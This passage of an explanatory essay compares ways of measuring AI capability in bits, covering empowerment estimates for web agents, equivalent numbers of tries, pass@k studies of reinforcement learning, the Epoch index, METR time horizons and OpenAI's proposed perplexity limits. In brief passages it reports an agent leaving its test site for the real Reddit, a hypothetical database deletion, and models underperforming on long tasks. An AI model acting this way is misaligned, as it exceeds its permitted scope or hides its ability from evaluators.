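| Shop | 16%, 0.50 bits | 13%, 0.69 bits | 15%, 0.55 bits |

GPT-4o had the highest empowerment in all four domains, although o3 completed more tasks in three of them. Song and colleagues compared empowerment with a discounted reward rather than the success rate. This reward gives less credit for successes that take more steps, and o3 took more steps. They report correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between empowerment and this reward in the first three domains, and no relation in the shop.

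The high correlations are based on very few models. Song and colleagues present them as rank correlations, but with four models and no ties, a rank correlation must be a multiple of 0.2. The published averages for the three OpenAI models give linear correlations of 0.94, 0.86 and 0.83, so the reported figures seem to be linear and to leave out Qwen. GPT-4o ranks first on both measures in GitLab and Reddit, but the order of the other two OpenAI models is reversed from one measure to the other.

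Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the rank correlation was only 0.39. Unrelated quantities would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven. The best of the simpler alternatives, the variety of pages visited, reached 0.16. The correlation was low partly because the domains differ. In the shop, every OpenAI model scored about 0.5 bits or more, and success was probably limited by the models' reasoning about prices rather than their ability to get to the right pages.

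Qwen did poorly on the Reddit tasks but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o-mini and o3. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test site for outside websites, most often the real Reddit. Its actions still determined which pages it saw next, so the measure correctly recorded influence, but that influence didn't help with the tasks.

Something similar happened in τ-bench, a benchmark in which models handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On airline tasks, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74 bits, the same order as their rewards. On retail tasks, where they passed only 3 to 7 per cent, the order reversed. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, each with its own error message. Since the calls predicted the messages, the estimator counted this as control. Evaluators should therefore check what high-scoring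 agents did, especially when those agents rarely succeed.

All these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The newest, o3, dates from April 2025, and most of the others from 2024 or earlier. None of the OpenAI models completed more than about one in six WebArena tasks. It is unclear whether the relation would hold for agents that usually succeed, since they may also act more predictably, and more predictable actions carry less information.

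The method takes few extra resources for anyone who already runs such tests. Song and colleagues found that the estimates stabilized with about half their data, and that training the predictors for WebArena added about 5 per cent to the cost of collecting the runs.

### When an agent logs in

In another experiment, Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from the shop's administration pages. The agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before it could do its task. They call that page hidden, although their standard instructions for the agent include its address. GPT-4o logged in in 137 of 182 runs when it could see its previous step. It failed in all 20 runs without that memory, and GPT-4o-mini failed in all 182.

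A successful login opens many pages that the agent couldn't reach before, so effective empowerment should rise when the agent types valid credentials, and it did. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094, averaged within each run and then across runs. For passwords alone, the figures were 0.154 and −0.112 bits. For usernames, the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 22 invalid entries, or because a valid username achieves nothing without the password.

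The true score of an action can't be negative, because it is the KL divergence between the futures that follow the action and those that follow the agent's usual mixture of actions. So the negative figures show that the estimates can be wrong by at least 0.1 bits, more than a quarter of the difference between valid and invalid entries. In the ordinary version of the site, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits over all its actions, so a score of 0.27 bits doesn't by itself mark an action as unusual, though the two versions may not be comparable. The experiment shows that the estimator can distinguish valid from invalid credentials, but it doesn't show that the estimator can distinguish logins from an agent's other actions.

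### Options that nobody wants

Potential empowerment measures how many options an agent has, regardless of their value. Song and colleagues acknowledge that having more options isn't always better. Someone negotiating a salary, for example, would rather have one strong job offer than several poor ones.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an extreme case. A person wants one of four goals and has three steps to reach it, and a robot can help in one of two ways. If the robot opens the way to the goals, the person can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or never reach one. That makes 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits. The robot can instead block the goals and let the person flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment will therefore choose the switches, which prevents the person from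 ever reaching their goal.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that avoids this. For every goal a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power is

log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ

They suggest setting ζ to 2, which favours reliable options. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of four goals they pursue then has 2 bits of power, while someone with a 50% chance of reaching each has 0. The switches add nothing unless flipping them is on the list of goals. The evaluator needn't know which goal the person has, but must draw up the list and predict how the person would pursue each one.

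Empowerment and the ability to reach goals can rank states differently even when every outcome is a possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random one-step worlds of this kind, each with 50 states. Their results imply that the two measures rank a pair of states in the same order about 79 per cent of the time.

Ji and colleagues dealt with useless options by choosing which variables to count. They trained agents to seek empowerment in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and counted only an agent's control over what it was carrying. Including health would have rewarded an agent for learning to lower its health at will. With this restriction, the agents learned to make tools and to build houses at night, when enemies appear. The researchers had not set these as goals, but they had chosen in advance which changes would count.

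### Influence on others, and actions taken once

Song and colleagues also say that their measure misses indirect influence on other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. The definition of empowerment doesn't exclude such influence. Abel and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob playing poker, where each player's observations are the other's actions. Alice's empowerment then equals Bob's plasticity, and it grows with her pile of chips because more chips let her make more different bets.

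Most of an agent's influence on people doesn't appear in its records. If an agent's email persuades a manager to approve a purchase the following week, the agent may see the same pages for the rest of its run as it would have if the email had failed. The email then adds nothing to the score, although it may have been the most important thing the agent did.

An action that an agent takes only once can barely change the measurement, even if its effects are recorded. Suppose an agent visits a certain page 1,000 times and deletes a database on just one of those visits. The choice of whether to delete it can add at most 0.011 bits to the average for that page. The limit would be the same if the agent had changed a font instead.

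The deletion alone could score as high as log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so an evaluator looking for warning signs should examine individual actions as well as averages. But the predictors learn an action's consequences from repeated examples. Song and colleagues had 989 attempts to enter credentials, while the evaluator here has only one deletion.

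## Counting the search that would match the result

None of the measures so far accounts for effort. An agent that tries 4,096 programs and keeps the fastest can score 12 bits, and so can an agent that writes a single good program. The difference in effort matters to anyone who pays for the computing or wants to know how skilful a system is.

A reader of Armstrong's 2012 follow-up turned the common explanation of bits as a number of random tries into an estimate. The evaluator assumes that something drew N results from the baseline and kept the best, then finds the N that best accounts for the actual result.

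### Estimating the number of tries

Let v be the share of baseline results that are worse than the one achieved. The calculation for best-of-n gave the density with which the best of N draws lands at this rank. If the evaluator holds v fixed and varies N, the same expression is the likelihood of N, which measures how well each N predicts the result:

likelihood of N = N × vᴺ⁻¹

The log-likelihood of N is ln N + (N − 1) ln v, which is highest when 1/N = −ln v, so the best estimate is N = 1/(−ln v). If one baseline result in 4,096 is at least as good as the observed result, v is 4,095/4,096 and −ln v is almost exactly 1/4,096, so N is about 4,096.

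A single result leaves N very uncertain. The best of 104 draws would reach this rank only 2.5 per cent of the time, and the best of 15,100 would fail to beat it only 2.5 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent range for N runs from about 100 to about 15,000 (6.7 to 13.9 bits), a factor of roughly 150, even if the evaluator knows the rank exactly.

Repeating the measurement on independent tasks quickly narrows the range. With m tasks, the best estimate is m divided by the sum of −ln v over the tasks.

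| Tasks | 95 per cent range, if the estimate is 4,096 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 to 15,100 | 146 |
| 10 | 1,960 to 7,000 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 3,330 to 4,940 | 1.5 |

These ranges assume that the system performs like a random search of the same size on every task. Suppose an agent reaches one in 4,096 on nine tasks but does no better than a typical baseline result on the tenth. The estimate of N drops to 14 tries, although the agent still averages 10.9 bits. A search of 14 draws would reach one in 4,096 on only about one task in 300, whereas this agent did so on nine of ten. No single N describes this agent, so the evaluator should report the ten ranks instead.

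Pass-or-fail results give even less information about N. If a quarter of the base model's programs pass a test, the best of N passes with probability 1 − (3/4)ᴺ. This probability keeps rising with N, so a pass could come from one draw or a million and gives no finite best estimate of N.

Repeating a search multiplies the number of tries only if the system actually searches at random. If a system draws 4,096 random programs and keeps the best, then running it 100 times and keeping the best overall is the same as drawing 409,600. An agent that always returns the same program gains nothing from the extra runs.

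### Charging for computing

The equivalent number of tries is how many a random search would need, not a measure of the work the system did. In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means the system can handle many kinds of problem. Others have tried to measure this breadth by averaging over many environments. To measure efficiency, Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used. This would rate human engineers above natural selection, which needed billions of years and an enormous number of trials.

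The economist Robin Hanson objected that simple division makes little sense and suggested studying how output changes with each input instead. Yudkowsky agreed that the division was naive. A mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and one that gets 80 bits from two trillion have the same ratio, but the second may be much better designed.

Random search takes about a trillion tries to get 40 bits, and doubling the tries adds only about 1 more. Doubling the bits to 80 would take about a trillion times as many tries. Dividing bits by tries also favours stopping early. A single random try averages 1.44 bits, while the best of 4,096 averages 12.8, or 0.003 bits per try. The same method therefore looks about 460 times as efficient if it stops after one try.

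It is fairer to measure both the agent's result and its computing in draws from the base model. Suppose the coding agent matches the result of 4,096 draws but uses only as much computing as 64. It has reduced the computing needed by a factor of 64. In bits, the evaluator subtracts the base-2 logarithm of the draws' worth of computing used from the score, which leaves 12 − 6 = 6. An agent that got its 12 bits by drawing 4,096 programs would score 0.

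This works when computing is the only resource that counts. There is no natural way to convert between time, memory and human help, and Yudkowsky thought we might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and many pairs have no ranking. Efficiency is also different from power. As a later reader pointed out, people would call a supercomputer that reasons like a nine-year-old more intelligent than a phone that reasons like an eight-year-old, even if the phone used a thousandth of the resources.

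### Difficulty as program length plus running time

A measure of difficulty based on the work of the computer scientist Leonid Levin also takes the logarithm of effort. Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter, in *Can we measure the difficulty of an optimization problem?*, define a problem's difficulty as the smallest value, over all programs that solve it, of

length of the program in bits + log₂(running time)

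A short program might search through every possible answer, which takes a long time, while a longer one might contain the answer and print it at once. The formula treats one extra bit of program length as equal to a doubling of the running time. Alpcan and colleagues require each program to supply a proof with its answer, so that it can't just print the answer unexplained. For example, a sketch of the proof that 3x² + x is largest at x = 1, when x lies between −1 and 1, takes ten short lines.

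Exhaustive search always works, so the difficulty can exceed the logarithm of the number of possible answers by at most a constant, apart from the computation needed to list them. If only one answer is right and the baseline is uniform, that logarithm is also the optimization power of finding it. Optimization power therefore gives an upper limit on difficulty but no lower limit. So the subtraction and the logical formula could both score 100 bits, although only the subtraction has a known program that is both short and fast.

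A commenter gave Yudkowsky a more extreme pair of tasks in 2008. One is to write 10 million bits in which every bit matches its neighbours. Only all zeros and all ones qualify, so success measures as 9,999,999 bits of optimization. The other is to write 10 million bits that play as a pleasant song when read as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success measures as fewer bits, although composing a song seems much harder.

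Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program for it. For someone who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one is right, the first task is harder. This defends bits well as a measure of rarity, but it implies that they don't measure difficulty for anyone with a better method than guessing. Levin's sum puts the tasks in the expected order. A one-line program writes 10 million zeros in about 10 million steps, and that running time adds only about 23 bits to the program's length. Nobody knows a comparably short and fast program for writing songs.

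The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has used Levin's sum to rate the difficulty of test questions. His early tests asked for the next letter in a series, and a question's difficulty depended on the shortest and fastest program that would generate the series. In later work, a task's difficulty is the complexity of the simplest policy that does it acceptably well. The tester then plots success against difficulty, so a system gets more credit for solving a hard problem than for hitting a tiny target in an easy one.

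In principle, the tester can find the smallest sum because they can discard any program that runs too long, which isn't an option when looking for the shortest program for each policy in Kosoy's prior. But the number of programs to try doubles with each extra bit of program length, so in practice the best known program gives only an upper limit on the difficulty.

### What an observation is worth

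Information is a resource too. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much it can help a controller reduce entropy, or uncertainty about a system's state:

reduction in entropy ≤ largest reduction possible without observing + bits observed

Suppose a system is in state 0 or 1, and a controller can either leave it alone or switch it to the other state. If both states are equally likely, a controller that can't see the state leaves 1 bit of uncertainty whatever it does. A controller that can see the state switches 1 to 0 and leaves 0 alone, so the system always ends in 0, and observing one bit has removed one bit of uncertainty. If the controller also had an action that set the state to 0, it could remove that uncertainty without observing the state.

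The "largest reduction possible without observing" is the largest over all starting distributions, not just the actual one. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains why this is necessary. Suppose a lock has 32 settings and a controller tries to guess the current one. A correct guess resets the lock to the first setting, and a wrong guess sends it to one of the other 31 at random. If the lock starts in one of two settings with equal probability, the controller's best guess without looking raises the entropy by 2.5 bits. One bit of information tells the controller which of the two settings is the current one, so it always guesses correctly and lowers the entropy by 1 bit. The observation therefore makes a difference of 3.5 bits from this starting point. The theorem still holds because the largest reduction without observing,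 over all starting distributions, is zero.

The theorem concerns how narrowly a controller confines a system, not whether the final state is good. John Wentworth, whose work on description length appeared earlier, asked a question closer to optimization, namely how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can make possible. He gave a system a random goal and measured how much information the final outcome carried about that goal. He conjectured that each observed bit could add at most one bit of optimization.

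A commenter's attempts at a counterexample led Wentworth to one that worked. A system can choose any million-bit message, but the message gets through only if the system also enters a random 50-bit password. The expected amount transmitted is about a billionth of a bit if the system hasn't seen the password and a million bits if it has. Observing 50 bits therefore multiplies the expected amount by about 2⁵⁰, which is a doubling for each bit observed.

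Wentworth also argued informally that observing one bit can't do much more than double what a system achieves. A system that hasn't seen the bit can guess it and will be right half the time, so it should achieve about half as much. But in the two-state example, one observed bit raises the total from 0 to 1, which is more than doubling.

A later essay by another writer pointed out that a password has so much power only because somebody has already built the lock. The holder must also know how the lock works, and describing this fully could take more bits than the password unlocks. But short rules can describe very large systems, so the essay found no firm limit.

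In the login experiment, a short username and password opened many new pages. If an evaluator gives the password to an agent but not to the baseline, much of the agent's score comes from the password. The evaluator should give the agent and the baseline the same files and access, or report how these differed.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

With AI models, evaluators can count attempts directly. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose one model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, while another always solves 40 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest. The second model scores higher with one attempt, 40 per cent to 30, but the first scores higher with ten, 97 per cent to 40.

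Researchers have used this measure to ask whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained on problems whose answers a program can check. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the one-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the rate at 256 attempts.

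Guessing could explain part of this, since a model that makes hundreds of attempts may give the right number for the wrong reasons. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved on a school mathematics test. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results were similar for programming, where passing all the tests by luck is very hard. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

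Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning might have this limit. A common method samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. In their tests on five models, ordinary training lowered the average success rate at 256 attempts by 0.5 percentage points. In each of three rounds, they then added a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve. Reinforcement learning after this help brought the rate to 9.8 points above that of the base models.

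Small differences in success rate over many attempts are easy to overinterpret. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate with one attempt by 2.1 points but lowered its success rate with 64 attempts from 0.667 to 0.633. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would mean one fewer problem solved.

The same caution applies to evidence on the other side. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions by searching. Some questions required it to use the result of one search in the next, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved 81 and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five that the base model had missed, and missed one that the base model had solved. The researchers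 conclude that training expanded what the agent could do. But if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 per cent of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that were not part of the training, the model gained three and lost three. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts on average, it is more likely than not to fail all 64 attempts, so some changes of this kind are luck.

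*KARL* (2026) found a larger effect in another search agent. After three rounds of training, the agent's average score with one attempt matched the base model's best of eight, and its best of two beat the base model's best of sixteen. The eightfold difference in attempts is about 3 bits in the terms used above. The paper takes these results as evidence of new abilities, but the comparison stops at sixteen attempts, so it doesn't show how the base model would do with a thousand.

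The starting point also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through its initial training. The model's success rate on school mathematics rose both with one attempt per problem and with 32. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer because the effect depends on what the base model can already do. Training makes complete solutions more common if the model sometimes finds them already, but it may have nothing to reward if the model can do every step and never combines them. In Qu's experiments with small models, some versions that had mastered every step learned nothing from reinforcement learning until they were given a few examples of combined steps.

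No finite number of failed attempts can show that a model lacks an ability rather than using it very rarely. It is more useful to estimate how many attempts the base model would need to succeed. If training raises the success rate from one in a million to one in two, the ability is new for nearly every practical purpose, even if the base model could have produced the same answer. Making many attempts also helps only if someone can recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. For example, it is easy to run tests on a thousand candidate programs, but few people would read a thousand legal opinions to find a sound one.

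### The attempts behind 372 results

*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) describes a much larger set of results from a much stronger model. On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, then withdrew three of them over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each.

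The number of tries, 4,000, is as important as the number of successes, 372. A system that made progress on such problems once in 4,096 tries would succeed about once in 4,000 tries on average, so a single success would be weak evidence of anything better. Such a system could not plausibly produce 372 successes by luck. Someone who saw only the manuscripts could not calculate the success rate, which was about 9 per cent.

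One prompt can involve many attempts, because a system can work on many solutions in parallel and return the best. If each prompt led to one attempt, the success rate per attempt was 9 per cent. If each led to a hundred independent attempts, and the problems were equally hard, a rate of 0.1 per cent per attempt would give the same 372 results. The two per-attempt rates differ by about 6.6 bits.

Proof checking makes such hidden searches more practical. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) puts the share of papers with computer-checkable proof code at about 45 per cent. When a computer can reject bad proofs, extra attempts use more computing but little human time. To compare this model with another, an evaluator would need the number of attempts per problem, the computing used for each, and how the system chose which to keep.

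## Rating a deployed model's capability

OpenAI's 372 mathematical results show that its model is strong, but not how it compares with a rival or how well it would keep a company's accounts. A capability rating has to compare models across different tasks and predict how well they do real work. It should also be hard for developers to game and require few enough resources for an outside evaluator to calculate.

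Public policy depends on these ratings too. In 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, pointed out in 2025 that such commitments take effect only when a model reaches a threshold, so they rely on accurate measurement. It also warned that capability evaluations were not on track to fill this role.

### What a bit is worth

Suppose a model completes a task once in 1,024 tries, a second version succeeds half the time, and a third always succeeds. A success counts as 10 bits measured against the first model, 1 bit against the second and 0 against the third. The first improvement therefore gains 9 bits and the second gains 1.

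Suppose one model needs 1,024 tries on average to produce a success, a second needs two and a third needs one. The second model then rates 9 bits above the first, and the third rates 1 bit above the second. That seems fair if the user can easily check results. But many users can't, or need several successes in a row. If a job has ten such steps and failures are independent, the second model completes the whole job only once in 1,024 tries on average, while the third always completes it. A 1-bit improvement on each step becomes a 10-bit improvement on the job.

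Other scales divide the credit differently. Here the last model fails once in 1,024 tries instead of never.

| Success rate | Surprise at a success, in bits | Average optimization power against the first model, in bits | Base-2 logarithm of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 0.01 | −10 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1,023 in 1,024 | 0.001 | 9.99 | 10 |

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the last two scales, both improvements count equally. But the score on the odds scale keeps rising as failures become rarer and would be infinite if success were certain, while average optimization power can't exceed 10 bits. An evaluator should also report the success rate itself, so that users can apply whichever scale suits them.

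An easy task also limits every system's score. If the base model passes a quarter of the time, a pass is worth 2 bits, whether the system is barely competent or better than any human. Scores have also approached a limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 on which random guessing gets 25 per cent. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93 per cent without cheating. More questions of the same kind would raise every system's total but would hardly help to separate the best models.

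Harder tasks raise the limit on what a test can measure, but if the baseline almost never succeeds, sampling it can't show how many bits a pass is worth. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on problems nobody has solved. OpenAI's mathematics problems were a test of this kind. They set a high limit, but nobody knows in advance how hard each one is.

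### Averaging over every environment

A single task measures only one ability. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed averaging over every environment that a computer program could simulate. In each one, the agent takes actions and receives observations and rewards, with an expected total reward between 0 and 1. Its universal intelligence is

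Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. As in Kosoy's prior, shorter programs get more weight, so simple environments count most. An agent still needs to do well in many different environments to score highly.

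The measure averages rewards instead of bits, so the size of a gain counts and the evaluator doesn't need a baseline. However, someone has to put the rewards from different environments on a common scale. The measure also doesn't account for effort, so an agent that searches every possible plan scores the same as one that finds the best plan immediately.

The weights depend on the programming language, or "reference machine". Suppose a game takes 5 bits to describe in one language and a maze takes 10, while in another language the lengths are reversed. An agent that is perfect at the game and useless in the maze gets 1/32 from the two tasks in the first language and 1/1,024 in the second. An agent with the opposite abilities gets the same two scores in reverse, so the choice of language determines which agent ranks higher.

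The limit on how much a change of language can matter also applies to Kosoy's prior, but it is little help here because a difference of even 5 bits changes a weight by a factor of 32. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that any computable policy can score as close as we like to the maximum under some choice of reference machine.

No program can calculate K for every environment, so Legg and Joel Veness built a practical version of the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs in a language based on BF, which has only eight commands, and used each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so simpler environments get more weight without anyone having to find the shortest program for each. They stopped programs that ran too long and averaged an agent's rewards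 over the rest. More sophisticated learning agents generally scored higher, as Legg and Veness had expected.

This test takes little compute for small agents, but its results still depend on BF. Random BF programs also have little in common with the work people give language models, so a model could be excellent at bookkeeping but poor at guessing which symbol a random program will reward.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

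The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, averages over tests that people actually use. It is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025), which uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The predicted score is

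score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. On a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and one 30 points above should score 95 per cent. Epoch finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the published results.

This method handles easy tests much better than adding up bits does. Once every leading model scores nearly 100 per cent on a benchmark, harder benchmarks determine their order. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch can rate a model from any subset of the benchmarks. But the method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, so it can't represent a model that is brilliant at mathematics and poor at everything else.

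According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, GPT-5 scored 150 that August, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 159 in March 2026. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites Epoch's estimate that the best scores are rising by 16.6 points a year. On the invented benchmark, a gain of 16.6 points multiplies the odds of success by about five, which raises a model's chance of success from 50 to 84 per cent.

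The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for utility. Epoch chose them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 159 therefore doesn't mean that it is 6 per cent more capable than GPT-5.

Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to a companion set of notes, *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. For example, o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version and 147 on Epoch's.

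### METR's time horizons

METR, an independent evaluator, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human professional. It times people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50 per cent.

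Suppose an agent completes 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its 50 per cent time horizon is four hours. Someone who needs 80 per cent reliability can use it only for tasks of up to about an hour, so METR also reports horizons at 80 per cent. The curve of success against task length uses the odds scale, and in this example each fourfold increase in length divides the odds by four.

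In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was a little under an hour. That November, it estimated 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 per cent range from under 2 hours to over 20. The range was wide because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. As of late 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR titled its November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

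Time horizons are easier than index points to relate to work, but METR has to pay a week's wages for each expert it tests on a week-long task. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, which many real jobs lack.

### Applying the four tests

| Measure | Compares models across tasks | Predicts real work | Resists gaming | Affordable for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
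| Optimization power | Only with the same tasks and baselines | Only for work like the tasks | Poorly, if the developer chooses the baseline | Up to about 12 bits by sampling |
| Divergence from the base model | No | No | No, since changes of style add bits | Only with both models' token probabilities |
| Effective empowerment | Partly | Mixed evidence from few models | No, since useless variety can add bits | Yes, given records of runs |
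| Equivalent attempts | Only with the same baseline | Where people can check answers | Partly, if the attempts are public | Expensive when successes are rare |
| Universal intelligence, practical version | Yes, for a fixed reference machine | No evidence for language models | Partly, since the programs are random | Yes, for small agents |
| Epoch index | Yes | Partly | Partly, since it uses many benchmarks | Yes, using published results |
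| METR time horizon | Mostly within software | Partly | Better if the tasks stay private | No, since people must do long tasks |

The Epoch index is the best general rating of the seven, and time horizons are easier to interpret for software. But developers can train on questions like those in the benchmarks, which raises the index more than ability at work. A model may also perform below its ability on long tasks, as Everitt and colleagues found when models built towers of blocks.

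Optimization power is better suited to a narrower question, such as how two coding agents compare on one company's programming jobs. An evaluator can fix the baseline, run both agents and say how rare each result would have been under that baseline.

### Perplexity as a proposed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another metric based on information. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Pachocki regards a language model as a compressor, since a good predictor can store text in fewer bits, and believes that better compression is the main driver of progress in AI.

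The calculation uses the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. If these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the surprises are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, which average 1.75 bits. This average is the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. The perplexity is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so the model was as uncertain as if choosing among 3.4 equally likely tokens.

Optimization power and log-perplexity both use minus the logarithm of a probability, but they measure different things. Optimization power uses the probability that a baseline would do at least as well as the system did, so a high score is good. A low log-perplexity is good, because it means the model assigned high probability to text that someone else wrote. Perplexity therefore measures how well a model predicts text, which doesn't require the model to hit any target. A model that perfectly predicted a weak chess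 player's moves would have a log-perplexity of 0 on that player's games, but if it played those moves, it would play as badly as that player.

Perplexity is closer to KL divergence. A model's average loss equals the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce, plus the KL divergence D(text‖model). The entropy is the same for two models tested on the same text, so the difference in their losses is the difference in their KL divergences.

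overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures are in nats per token, as is usual, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 saves about 0.33 bits per token, or 332 bits over a file of 1,000 tokens. A score of 332 bits of optimization power would be extraordinary, but here it is the sum of a thousand slightly better predictions.

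Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. It also includes the proposal that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

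OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and they wanted developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

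Unlike MMLU, perplexity does not reach a ceiling until a model nears the entropy of the text, and it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. A METR employee, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of it.

### A sudden fall in loss

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published an analysis of OpenAI's data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). The data are log-perplexities for 13 models, all measured on text from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to them and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five months at the later rate and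 would take nearly three years at the earlier one.

Thirteen models from one company can't show whether the faster rate will last. A commenter, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the sudden fall is partly a recovery from an unusual delay. The data fit that explanation, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

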